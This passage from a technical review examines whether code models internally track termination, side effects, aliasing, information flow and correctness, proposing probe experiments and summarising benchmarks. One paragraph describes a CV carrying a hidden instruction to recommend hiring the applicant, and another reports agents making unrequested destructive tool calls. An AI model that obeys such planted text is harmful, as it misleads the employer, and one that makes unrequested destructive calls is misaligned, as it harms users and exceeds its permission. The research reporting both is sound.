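| `while n > 1`, subtract 2 | Halts | Halts | Halts |
| `while n != 1`, subtract 1 | Halts | Halts | Loops |

A probe that only detected `!=` and predicted a loop would be right in six of the nine cases, no better than always predicting "halts". Nine cases are far too few to train a probe, but the pattern generalises. For whole numbers with k above 0, the loop

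```python
while n != a:
    n = n - k
```

halts exactly when n is at least a and n − a is a multiple of k. A researcher can therefore generate thousands of programs with different values of n, a and k, and label every one correctly without running it. Choosing the values so that half of the `!=` programs halt would make the operator useless as a cue within that group.

The probe should read the hidden state at the end of the program, before the model writes any reasoning. It would have to beat classifiers given the code but not the hidden states. A network like the one Alon and David (2022) trained to estimate termination in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination* would make a strong baseline. A linear probe has an advantage here over a more powerful one because it can't easily work out divisibility from the separate values of n, a and k. If the linear probe succeeded on values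 absent from its training data, the model would probably have done most of the calculation.

The researcher would then run the probe on pairs of programs. Its prediction should change only where the table shows a change in behaviour, and not when the researcher renames the variables or deletes the line that writes to the log. Testing the probe on nested loops and real code would show whether it had learned to detect halting or only patterns specific to this family of loops.

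If the probe failed, the model might still represent the facts needed to work out the answer. Separate probes could test whether it represents that n is above a, and that n − a is a multiple of k. Finding both facts but not the answer would suggest that the model combines them only when it reasons in writing. A researcher could test this by checking whether the answer becomes decodable from the hidden states during the reasoning, before the model states it.

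The last step is to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a program calls `f(4, False)` and then runs `print("done")`, and the researcher asks the model what it prints. The program prints nothing with `!=`, because the call never halts, and "done" with `>`. The researcher would take the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and swap in its value from the other version, leaving the rest unchanged. They would ask for an immediate answer so that the model could not correct the edit by rereading the code. If the model uses that information, the swap should change its answer from nothing to "done" in one version and from "done" to nothing in the other. The same swap for `f(7, False)` should not change the answer, because both versions halt and print "done".

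## Do models track side effects?

No one appears to have published a probe for purity, side effects or aliasing in a code model. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) describes earlier probing work on syntax, identifiers, program equivalence and correctness, but none on purity. Most of the existing evidence comes from models' answers to questions, usually about something close to side effects, such as which variables share memory or whether a program ends in an error.

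The closest evidence from hidden states concerns variable binding, the link between a name and its value. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) used 1,000 random programs with variables named `a` to `z` and picked out the 30 numbers in each hidden state that best revealed a variable's name. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, all mentions of the same variable formed one tight cluster, regardless of the surrounding code. This is not very surprising, because the name is in the text at that token. Tracking side effects also requires a model to handle aliasing, where it has to connect different names instead of separating them. In `add_zero`, for example, `recent` and `items` are two names for the same list.

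### Visible effects and hidden ones

Side effects should be easier to detect than endless loops in one respect, because many of them are visible in a single line of code. For example, `print(total)`, `open(path, "w")` and `log.append(steps)` each name an action and its target. By contrast, no single line of `f` shows that the loop never ends when `n` is 4.

Other effects are harder to see. The line `x.append(y)` changes `x` if `x` is a Python list. If `x` was a pandas table, older versions of that data library returned a new table and left `x` unchanged. A reader who doesn't know the type of `x` can't tell what the line does, because the type determines which code runs (dynamic dispatch). Similarly, a function that only calls a function passed to it as an argument has whatever effects the passed function has.

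The code that causes an effect may also be in another file or a library. This limits every analyser, not just language models. *PIP* (2025) describes a static analysis that examines C programs one file at a time, and 51% of the pointers it analysed might refer to memory outside the file. (A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address.)

Models make mistakes even about visible effects. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examined 129 wrong answers about whether a small edit changes what a Java or C program does. In 37 cases, the model got a rule of the language wrong, usually the effect of `++` or `--`. For example, `y = x++` gives `y` the old value of `x` and adds 1 to `x`. If `x` is a local variable, this is not a side effect of the whole function, but a model that misses the change will have the wrong program state from then on.

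### Changes through a second name

To find changes made through a second name, a model has to work out which names can refer to the same memory. The largest test of this is by Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Code Analysis*, a study that they revised in 2026 to cover 21 models. They took 342 cases from 40 C programs and asked which variables a pointer might refer to. For example, after the line

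```c
int *x = d > 0 ? &c : &d;
```

`x` points to `c` if `d` is positive and to `d` otherwise, so the correct answer is both `c` and `d`. The score for each pointer is the number of variables that the model's answer and the reference answer share, divided by the number that appear in either. Answering only `c` would score 1/2.

GPT-5-mini had the highest average score, 0.55, followed by GPT-5 with 0.52. Many other recent models scored around 0.3, and CodeLlama-13B scored 0.14. Most answers were completely right or completely wrong, so GPT-5-mini probably got about half the pointers exactly right. The scores may be slightly too low, because the reference answers come from Frama-C, a sound analyser that can list variables a pointer never refers to. A model that correctly leaves those out loses credit.

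The same models did better at following values from one variable to another, with a best F1 score of 0.90, although these programs were in Java and Solidity, not C. Ma and colleagues list aliasing among the factors that lowered accuracy on the Java projects.

*CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, tests whether models given a real C function and an input can tell if two pointers hold the same address at a certain line. The correct answers came from memory addresses recorded while the programs ran. Models did better on this task than on predicting which way a branch would go, but some open models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

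Roy and colleagues believe the models were matching patterns such as `p = q` to the definition of aliasing in the prompt. If so, the models would fail when the link between two pointers runs through several assignments or another function. The test has only 49 questions, which is too few to settle this, because a model that is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 70 to 90%.

The most direct behavioural test is to ask a model which parts of memory a function may change. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a C function that adds two numbers from a list `buf` and stores the sum at an address called `eaten`. The function first copies `buf[0]` to `eaten`, then adds `buf[1]`. If `buf` holds 3 and 5, the result is normally 8. But if the caller passes the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`, the copy overwrites the 5 with a 3, and the result is 6.

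Preguss, an earlier system based on a language model, correctly specified that the function changes only the memory at `eaten`. A verifier accepted its specification, which nevertheless allowed the call that returns 6. Zhou and colleagues therefore required a specification to state which regions must not overlap and which inputs affect each changed location, as well as what the function may change. They tested 84 functions from real C software:

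| Method | Functions with an error-free specification |
|---|---|
| Preguss | 28 |
| Language model revising its work after verifier feedback | 53 |
| The same, with results of a program analysis in the prompt | 54 |
| The same, with those results turned into clauses the model must keep | 78 |

The figure of 53 does not cleanly measure how often the model knew what a function changes, because feedback from the verifier helped the model, while the strict format and the verifier's time limit hurt it. Giving the model the results of the analysis hardly helped, so part of the difficulty was probably expressing the facts in the specification language. The model also made more basic mistakes, such as declaring that a function changed nothing when it wrote two outputs.

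### Calls to code the model cannot see

Roy and colleagues found that function calls were among the hardest single statements for models to predict, even calls to common Python modules such as `os` and `math`. Adding the functions' definitions to the prompt made little difference, so missing information was not the only problem. These questions were about the value a call returns, which a model could know without knowing what else the call changes.

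The models in *CodeSense* are also old. The strongest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open ones had at most 14 billion parameters. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), GPT-5.2 predicted 97.5% of program outputs correctly and Gemini 3 predicted all of them. But Gemini 3's accuracy fell to 68% when the variables were renamed, which suggests that even a perfect score can depend on surface cues.

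Models can also have trouble when a function's code is available but the call does not name the function directly. Ma and colleagues asked models to list which functions call which others in 75 small programs. The best models produced an acceptable list for 51 to 54 of the programs. The most common mistake was missing calls, especially those made through wrappers, callbacks (functions passed to other functions) and dynamic dispatch. A model that misses a call will also miss its side effects, unless it detects them some other way.

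Coding agents cannot see a tool's code when they know the tool only from its description. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, studied 128 such functions in simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. None of the original descriptions mentioned that a call deletes, sends or pays. They added labels stating whether each function only reads data and whether it is destructive, but the labels did not measurably change the behaviour of any of the eight models tested. The models may have ignored the labels, or they may already have inferred the side effects from names such as `delete_message`. Either way, an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to how well it tracks side effects. The leading model's task completion rate was 14.5 percentage points lower when unrequested destructive calls counted as failures.

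*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all used mutable variables and similar constructs in Scala, Haskell and OCaml programs that were supposed to be purely functional. The models may have picked this up from more common languages. The result is weak evidence about whether models track side effects, because changing a local variable is not a side effect.

### Predicting how a program ends

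Ending with an error instead of returning a value also counts as a side effect. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict such endings. It used the same small version of C and the same kinds of altered rules as the earlier experiment in which `+` could mean subtraction.

They started with 491 working programs and made five faulty copies of each. One copy divided by zero, and another took a remainder after dividing by zero. The others used an undeclared variable, or put `break` or `continue` outside a loop. The model received the language's rules and had to predict whether a program would succeed. If not, it also had to name the rule responsible. Random guessing was right 16 to 18% of the time. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest of the open models tested, had these scores with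 the small-step rules:

| Programs | Ordinary rules | Operators swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Translated by a language model | 97% | 70% | 83% |
| Machine-generated | 90% | 57% | 57% |

The 71% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored the new rules could still be right about most programs. When `*` and `/` swap meanings, a division by zero is written as `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless, but the other four faults look much the same as before.

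Marinov and colleagues also report that models often predict success for faulty programs. On the translated programs, such predictions accounted for 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's 822 mistakes. However, five in six programs were faulty. A model that made mistakes equally often on faulty and working programs would make about 685 of them on faulty ones, so these figures are not good evidence of a bias towards success.

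The language in this test has no functions, pointers, input or output. A model's errors therefore cannot come from two names for the same memory or from unseen code, and a good score is weak evidence that the model tracks the side effects that are hardest to find.

### What a probe could score by spotting words

Because so many effects are visible in the text, a purity probe could do well just by detecting words such as `append`, `open` and `print`. Suppose 80% of the functions with side effects in a dataset contain such a word, and 10% of the pure functions do. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, a classifier based only on these words will have 85% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. Researchers might well take that score as evidence that a model represents purity.

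Short functions that take a list called `items` show how such a classifier fails:

| Body of the function | Contains `append`? | Changes the caller's list? |
|---|---|---|
| `items.append(0)` | Yes | Yes |
| `new = list(items)`, then `new.append(0)` | Yes | No |
| `items += [0]` | No | Yes |
| `items = items + [0]` | No | No |

In Python, `+=` extends the existing list, while `items + [0]` creates a new one, so the last two rows do different things even though they look equivalent.

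### A purity probe that would count as evidence

Labels for a purity probe should come from running the functions and recording what changes. Kovalenko and Redchych called each of their 128 functions in many situations and compared the state of the service before and after. They classified 49 as writing data and 79 as only reading it. For Python functions, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) lists what to record besides the returned value: changes to arguments, calls to outside services, printed output and exceptions.

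Comparing a program's state before and after a run misses temporary changes, so researchers should record every write and decide in advance whether temporary ones count. Running a function also cannot prove that it is pure. One of Kovalenko and Redchych's functions returned an error in all 82 recorded calls, so they labelled it as read-only, although a successful call might have changed something. It is safer to reserve the "pure" label for functions simple enough for a sound analyser to check.

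The programs themselves should make single words useless as clues. This version of `add_zero` gives the caller's list a second name and also makes a copy of it:

```python
def add_zero(items):
    recent = items
    spare = list(items)
    recent.append(0)
```

Swapping the right-hand sides of the two assignments, or changing which list the last line appends to, gives four versions:

| | `recent.append(0)` | `spare.append(0)` |
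|---|---|---|
| `recent = items`, `spare = list(items)` | Changes the caller's list | Changes only the copy |
| `recent = list(items)`, `spare = items` | Changes only the copy | Changes the caller's list |

Every version contains `append` and `list`, and neither the assignments nor the last line alone predicts the answer. A linear probe should read the hidden state after the `append` line. It can't work out the answer from these two facts stored separately, just as it couldn't tell whether a sum is odd or even from whether each number is odd or even. If the probe succeeds on new programs of this kind, the model itself has probably combined the two facts.

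The probe's output should not change when the variables have random or misleading names, such as `backup` for the caller's own list. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* similarly combined edits that introduced a single fault with edits that changed only a program's appearance, but it studied code correctness rather than side effects.

The researcher should then test the same probe, without retraining it, on other ways of sharing an object. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) lists several that cause bugs in Python. For example, `copy(grid)`, unlike `deepcopy(grid)`, copies the outer list but leaves its rows shared, so changing a cell in the copy also changes the original. Another is a default argument such as `items=[]`, where Python creates the list once and reuses it in later calls.

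Finally, an intervention should test whether the model uses the information when it reasons about the changed object later. The researcher could add these lines after the function:

```python
data = [5, 6]
other = [5, 6]
add_zero(data)
print(len(data), data[-1], len(other))
```

The program prints `3 0 2` if `add_zero` changes the caller's list and `2 6 2` if it doesn't. As in the proposed termination test, the researcher would replace the value that the probe reads with the one from a version where `add_zero` has the opposite effect, then ask the model to answer immediately. If the model uses that information, the first two numbers should change together and the third should stay the same. An edit that only made the model more likely to answer "3" would not also change the second number from 6 to 0.

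Later tokens can use the unedited hidden states of the original code, so the researcher should make the swap at several tokens after the `append` line. If the answer still does not change, the model might have recomputed the effect from the code.

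## Do models track information flow?

In `f`, the write to `log` is both the side effect and the leak. A model can detect the write without detecting the leak, because detecting the leak requires comparing runs with different values of `secret`.

Researchers have mostly tested the easier task of following dependences, the links through which one part of a program may affect another. The best models do this fairly well when they can reason in writing. The evidence from hidden states is older and more limited, and no one appears to have published a probe for noninterference itself.

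### A benchmark for dependence

The most detailed test is *CORE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a static-analysis benchmark unrelated to Gao and colleagues' *CoRE*, which tested models on intermediate values. It contains 12,553 questions about 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines, split equally among C/C++, Java and Python. A custom analysis tool produced draft labels, which two of the researchers checked by hand. The questions cover data dependence, control dependence (a condition determines whether a line runs) and information flow, which here means a chain of data or control dependences from one variable to another. In `f`, such a chain leads from `secret` to `log` through the control dependence on `if secret`.

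The questions also take three forms. A model may have to say whether a relation exists, give a chain of direct links that proves it, or list every source that affects a given variable or line. For the final contents of `log`, a complete list would include `secret`, both assignments to `steps`, and both the original `n` and its updated value, because `n` controls how often `steps` changes. These are some of the scores on a subset of 1,584 questions:

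| Task | Relation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether it exists (F1) | Data dependence | 89% | 93% | 77% | 70% |
| | Control dependence | 92% | 92% | 89% | 77% |
| | Information flow | 95% | 92% | 82% | 77% |
| Give a correct chain | Data dependence | 90% | 86% | 69% | 62% |
| | Control dependence | 92% | 78% | 60% | 43% |
| | Information flow | 69% | 52% | 40% | 23% |
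| List every source | Data dependence | 49% | 42% | 21% | 12% |
| | Control dependence | 76% | 71% | 52% | 29% |
| | Information flow | 27% | 16% | 7% | 3% |

The answer to 291 of the 505 information flow questions is yes, so a model that always said yes would have an F1 of 73%, compared with 52% on data dependence. GPT-4o's 77% is only four points higher, so the first three rows are weak evidence that information flow is easy. The chains are more informative because a model is unlikely to guess a correct one, and every model's chain results are worst on information flow.

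The very low scores for listing every source of information flow may be due mainly to the length of the lists. An average list has 4 items for control dependence, 7.7 for data dependence and 17 for information flow, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. A model that got each item right 92% of the time, independently, would get whole lists of those lengths right in about 72%, 53% and 24% of cases. Gemini's actual scores are 76%, 49% and 27%, so it may be about equally good at finding each kind of source.

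### Where models lose the thread

Models were much less accurate on code with complicated control flow. The share of correct chains was 24 to 45 percentage points lower in functions with many conditions than in those with few. Length mattered less, and the share was 9 to 16 points lower in the longest functions than in the shortest. The share of source sets that models listed correctly was also up to 22 points lower when a `return` or `break` could end the code early.

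The largest drop came from dependences that run backwards through the text, as they can in a loop:

```python
while n > 0:
    a = b
    b = n
    n = n - 1
```

On the second pass, `a = b` gives `a` the value that the line below assigned to `b` on the first pass. When the source came after the target in the code like this, Claude 3.7's F1 fell by 49.5 points. Xie and colleagues attribute such drops to a bias towards reading from left to right. The models' design may contribute, because the hidden state at `a = b` can't reflect later lines. The model has to connect the two lines either in the hidden states of later tokens or in its written reasoning.

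These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were already a clear improvement on earlier ones. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (2024), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues edited the data and control dependences in programs written by four models, including GPT-3.5. The models were better at keeping their answer after a harmless edit than at changing it after an edit that altered the program's behaviour.

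In one of the study's examples, Nguyen and colleagues gave the small model phi-2 a function called `belowZero`, which normally adds up bank transactions and returns true if the balance ever becomes negative. They had removed the check, so the function returned true after the first transaction, whatever the balance. Phi-2 still described it as returning true if the total was below zero, which fitted the function's name but not its code.

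*Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) likewise found that models wrote code well but were poor at static analysis, including drawing data-flow graphs. Training them on analysis tasks made them better at the simpler kinds of analysis but not at coding. Evidently, those models could write programs without being able to state a program's dependences.

### Dependence without a leak

A perfect score on *CORE* would not show that a model can recognise leaks. The benchmark's prompt tells models to treat every condition as if it could be true or false, and not to rule out paths by working out what the program does. One of its examples sets `x` to 0 and then tests whether `x` is 0. Under the benchmark's rules, information flows from `x` to the assignment in the `else` branch, even though that branch never runs.

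Several endings for `f` show how the relations come apart. The table asks whether each relation leads from `secret` to the final contents of `log`:

| Code after the loop | Data dependence? | Information flow by *CORE*'s rules? | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if secret: log.append(steps)` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `log.append(secret)` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `log.append(secret - secret)` | Yes | Yes | No |
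| `if secret:` with `log.append(steps)` in both branches | No | Yes | No |
| `if n: log.append(steps)` | No | No | No |

The third row works like the earlier `secret * 0`. In the fourth row, the secret determines which line runs, but both lines do the same thing. A model could find either dependence on the secret by following links through the text, without comparing what the program does for different secrets.

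Dependence is still useful because its absence can prove that a program is safe. If no chain of dependences leads from a secret to a public output, changing the secret cannot change that output in runs that finish. The proof requires an analysis that finds every dependence, including those that arise when two names refer to the same object. If there is a chain, the program may or may not leak the secret.

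### Implicit flows in Android apps

Leak detectors for phone apps provide newer evidence on cases like `f`. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) gave language models tools for exploring an app's decompiled code and asked them to find paths from private data to places such as logs and network connections. They kept a reported leak only if it appeared in most of several runs. On DroidBench, a public collection of 190 small test cases, they compared the models with the default configuration of FlowDroid, a widely used taint tracker.

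| F1 on DroidBench | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | FlowDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Implicit flows | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Aliasing | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Qwen did well on most kinds of leak but missed or misjudged most of the implicit flows, a serious weakness that its overall score doesn't show. Gemini's 0.94 is the best behavioural evidence that a model can find leaks like the one in `f`. It isn't conclusive, because the categories average only ten cases each and the models may have seen this public benchmark in training.

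A test on five real apps reduces the second worry. Gemini reported 17 flows that FlowDroid had missed, and two experts confirmed 16 of them by reverse-engineering the apps. But Gemini missed several flows that FlowDroid had reported. Miazzo and colleagues do not say how many of the 16 were implicit.

The DroidBench results give little evidence about whether models raise false alarms when there is a dependence but no leak. Such false alarms could occur in the category for code that never runs, but that category probably has no real leaks. Without real leaks, F1 is 0 however well a system does, so the F1 of 0 for all three systems there doesn't show whether they raised false alarms.

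A checker can catch some mistakes about information flow. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) used a language model to summarise which inputs of a Go library method can affect which outputs. A separate algorithm then tried to prove that every flow the summary left out was impossible. The algorithm succeeded for 93% of the methods covered by 97 summaries, and the proven summaries caused no new false alarms. The model was therefore usually right to leave a flow out, at least for the data flows that taint analysis tracks.

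### Data flow in hidden states

All of these models could reason in writing or explore the code, so their answers provide little evidence of what the models represent while reading it. The main evidence about those representations comes from a group of older probing studies of data dependence.

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) used a linear probe on the hidden states of two tokens from a Java function to classify whether one token's value came directly from the other, was computed from it, or had no such link to it. Probes on every model they tested beat a baseline that always predicted the most common kind of link for that pair of tokens. Renaming variables made little difference.

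The task may have been too easy, however. Troshin and Chirkova chose the unlinked pairs at random, and two mentions of the same variable are much more likely to be linked than two random tokens. A probe could therefore do well by detecting matching names. This would still work if the variables were renamed consistently. A harder test would use two mentions of one variable with a new assignment between them, so the first value never reaches the second mention.

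Anand and colleagues found a weakness consistent with this. They checked how well hidden states grouped by type of link, without training a classifier. In the last layers of eight models, this method correctly identified 84 to 94% of real links but only 57 to 71% of unlinked pairs. In seven of the models, the three types of link did not form three neat groups, so a linear probe would probably miss some of the information.

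Control dependence matters more for `f`, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma and colleagues read both data and control dependence from CodeBERT, a small model, with a nonlinear probe. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the labels was above 0.6, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also counted the attention heads that gave significantly more weight to related tokens than to the rest. On Java programs, 1,253 of StarCoder's 1,920 heads did this for data dependence, but no head in StarCoder or CodeLlama did it for control dependence.

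If these models do not link a line to the condition that controls it, they should have trouble with implicit flows. But they could represent that link outside their attention weights, and the count used only 100 programs for each of the larger models.

Evidence that a model uses data dependence comes from a much simpler setting. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on chains of assignments, where one variable gets its value from another, mixed with irrelevant assignments. It learned to follow chains of every length tested. The researchers then used interchange interventions to trace how the number at the start of a chain reached the answer. Chains of assignments are good for studying explicit flows, but they have no branches and so no implicit flows.

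### Dependences between an agent's tool calls

The best-controlled probe in this area looks at dependencies between an agent's tool calls instead of between a program's variables. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent called tools, for example to look up a customer and then that customer's order. One call depended on another if its arguments contained text from the earlier call's output, such as a customer number.

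They trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the ends of two calls to predict whether the second depended on the first. The data came from 105 conversations with 1,129 pairs of calls, and Sun and Kazakov always tested the probe on conversations it had not seen:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.869 |
| Overlapping text, tool names and position | 0.830 |
| Position in the conversation only | 0.792 |
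| Probe with random labels, best of 500 | 0.565 |

The comparison with random labels greatly overstates the probe's performance, because most of its success could be achieved from the order of the calls alone. Its advantage over surface cues is 0.039, which is small but statistically significant. On another benchmark, where the model wrote out its whole plan at once, call order predicted the links so well that the hidden states added nothing.

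Sun and Kazakov also changed what the tools returned. Replacing a customer number with another valid one hardly affected the links that the probe found, while replacing a whole response with an empty one often did. This is expected if the probe tracks dependence, since a new number can pass between the same two calls. But only 32 of 120 replacements affected a value that a later call was supposed to use, so the test could have missed a small effect.

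Copying hidden states from a run with a different link slightly changed the probe's prediction at a later call, but never changed which call the agent made next. The information apparently spreads through the model, but there is no evidence that the agent uses it to choose its actions.

The labels also exclude leaks like the one in `f` when they occur through an agent's actions. Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result and books an appointment with a specialist only if the result is positive. The booking contains no text from the result, so the labels would show no dependence, but anyone who sees the booking learns that the result was positive. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the same gap in a security system that tracks data through an agent's tool calls. The system blocks direct flows, but an observer may still learn something from the order of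 the calls. Preventing this completely would require forbidding most publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything secret.

### How the probes measure up

Neither group of probes meets the five-part standard for showing that a model tracks a semantic property:

| Requirement | Data flow in code | Links between tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels for the property | Labels cover dependence, not leaks | Labels cover reused text only |
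| Better than surface cues | Yes, but against weak baselines | Yes, by a small margin |
| Changes only when the property does | Not tested | Partly |
| Stable under renaming and on new examples | Mostly, in one study | Yes, on new conversations |
| Interventions change behaviour as expected | Only for chains of assignments | No |

A probe for leaks would need programs in which dependence is always present, so that detecting it is no help. This function provides them:

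```python
def note(n, secret):
    a = n + 1
    b = n + 2
    if secret:
        log.append(a)
    else:
        log.append(b)
```

The function leaks `secret` because `a` and `b` differ. If both are `n + 1`, or both are `n + 2`, it leaks nothing, although `secret` still determines which line runs. In some versions, the same value should be written in two ways, such as `n + 2` and `n + 1 + 1`, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting whether the two expressions look alike. If a linear probe classified new versions correctly, that would be strong evidence that the model had compared the two possible outcomes.

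To test whether the model uses this comparison, a researcher could tell it that `n` was 7 and the new log entry is 8, then ask whether `secret` was true. For the version above, the answer is yes. If both variables are `n + 1`, the log entry doesn't reveal the answer. Swapping the part of the hidden state that the probe reads between these two versions should switch the model's answer. Swapping it between two versions that both leak should not change the answer, even if one appends 8 when the secret is true and the other when it is false.

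### Flow through the model itself

Some research on "information flow" in language models treats the model itself as the program and measures which parts of a prompt affect its output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to the vectors that represent one part of a prompt and calculates how much the next-token probabilities shift, in bits. In its example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend hiring the applicant at $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria. *GIF* does not require noninterference, because any token can slightly affect any later one, so almost every prompt would fail. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of measure can miss an input that determines the output, because small changes barely move the probabilities when the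 model is nearly certain. Its tool instead records how strongly the output attends to each input. Since a model can attend to an input without using it, the tool learns from labelled examples which inputs the model uses. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it correctly ruled out 44 to 66% of the inputs that did not affect the output. Such methods could show whether a patient's result in a prompt influenced a model's reply, but not whether the model can detect that `f` would reveal the result.

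## Do internal signals show that code is wrong or insecure?

Reviewers mostly want to know whether a program is correct and secure. Neither property depends on the program alone. `f` is correct if the task is to count how many times one can subtract 2 from an odd positive number before reaching 1, but wrong if the task covers every whole number. Security depends on a policy about who may see what and which inputs to distrust.

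Correctness and security each depend on many semantic properties. A program can be incorrect because it never halts, changes the wrong list or returns the wrong number. A probe that accurately predicts that code is incorrect might be responding to any of these, or only to something that tends to accompany mistakes.

### Finding a direction for correctness

Experimenters usually count a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect programs in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. This failed attempt, slightly simplified, uses the odd positions instead:

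```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

Their method has five steps:

1. Show the model the task with a correct program, then with an incorrect one, and record the hidden state at the last token each time.
2. Subtract one hidden state from the other, and repeat for many tasks.
3. Find the direction along which these differences vary most, and choose its sign so that correct programs tend to score higher.
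4. Do this at every layer, and keep the layer that works best on a separate set of pairs.
5. Score a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

In the main test, each task had four candidate programs, only one of them correct. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, the correct program had the highest score in 50 to 56% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing by the models' own confidence ratings found the correct program in 24 to 41% of cases. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability found it in only 5 to 6%.

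That last figure is so far below chance that it points to a surface cue. The correct program was always the benchmark's own solution, and the other three were always failed attempts by language models. Models evidently assigned the failed attempts higher probability, perhaps because they resembled code the models would generate. A direction could therefore score well by detecting whether a program came from the benchmark or a language model.

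This cue is absent when all the candidates come from the same model, but the direction still helped somewhat. On BigCodeBench, using the direction to choose among a model's own attempts raised the success rate by 51% on average, relative to the model's usual single answer. Choosing at random from the same attempts raised it by 32.5%, so the direction improved on random choice by roughly 14%.

### Removing the difference in source

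*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* tests the same four models more strictly. The researchers made each incorrect program by putting a single fault into the correct one, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept the program only if it failed the tests. The two programs therefore came from the same source and differed only in the fault.

A direction found from such pairs ranked the correct program above the faulty one in 83% of new pairs from BigCodeBench, where guessing would give 50%. If failed attempts by other models were as easy to tell apart, the direction should pick the correct program out of four at least 58% of the time (0.833³). In fact it did so less often than guessing. The table compares it with directions from other kinds of pairs, including pairs from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

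| Pairs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench, one in four | HumanEval, one in four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark solution and a model's failed attempt, same benchmark | 57% | 53% |
| The same kind of pair, from a third benchmark | 35% | 44% |
| Both programs written by one language model | 22% | 43% |
| Benchmark solution and a copy with one fault, same benchmark | 20% | 48% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction did better than guessing only when it came from pairs whose two code samples had different sources. This would fit a direction that mostly detected the source, but the set written by one model has only 20 tasks, which may be too few. On HumanEval, removing the difference in source lowered the score by only five points, so the direction there probably does reflect something about the faults.

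The single-fault direction may also measure how odd a program looks. Changing `return x` to `return None` often makes code look unnatural, whereas a strong model's failed attempt can look natural. A direction for oddness would rank many failed attempts above BigCodeBench's own solutions, to which the models assigned low probability. This could explain why accuracy was below 25%. A poor choice of layer also lowered accuracy. Choosing the layer with examples from BigCodeBench itself raised accuracy to 33%, but no layer averaged more than 37%.

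Across 576 tested combinations of model, data and method, no single approach worked best. On BigCodeBench, one version of the method was right in 71 to 77% of cases when it averaged the hidden states over the whole program, and in 48 to 54% when it used only the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better, with 65 to 75% against 50 to 64% for the average. Someone checking a new kind of code would not know in advance which to use.

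### Correctness before there is any code

Some of the signal exists before the model writes any code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each problem predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

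Longer problems tend to be harder, so Di Cicco used linear regression to remove the effect of length from every number in the hidden state. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from length alone. More flexible models of length did no better than 0.657.

The program didn't exist yet, so the probe cannot have detected its behaviour. The probe may have predicted what the model would write, but it could also have done well by estimating the problem's difficulty. Suppose the model solves 75% of the easier half of the problems and 5% of the harder half. It then solves 40% overall, as Di Cicco's model did. Using only the label "easy" or "hard" to predict success would give an AUROC of 0.86, which is between the probe's two results. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, so those labels would make a useful baseline.

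Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separated difficulty from correctness by comparing different answers to the same problem. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem in Python, C++ and Java. Linear probes then predicted which programs were correct. The table gives the AUROC over all programs, which rewards a probe for recognising hard problems, and over pairs of programs for the same problem, which does not:

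| Where the probe reads | Qwen, all programs | Qwen, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
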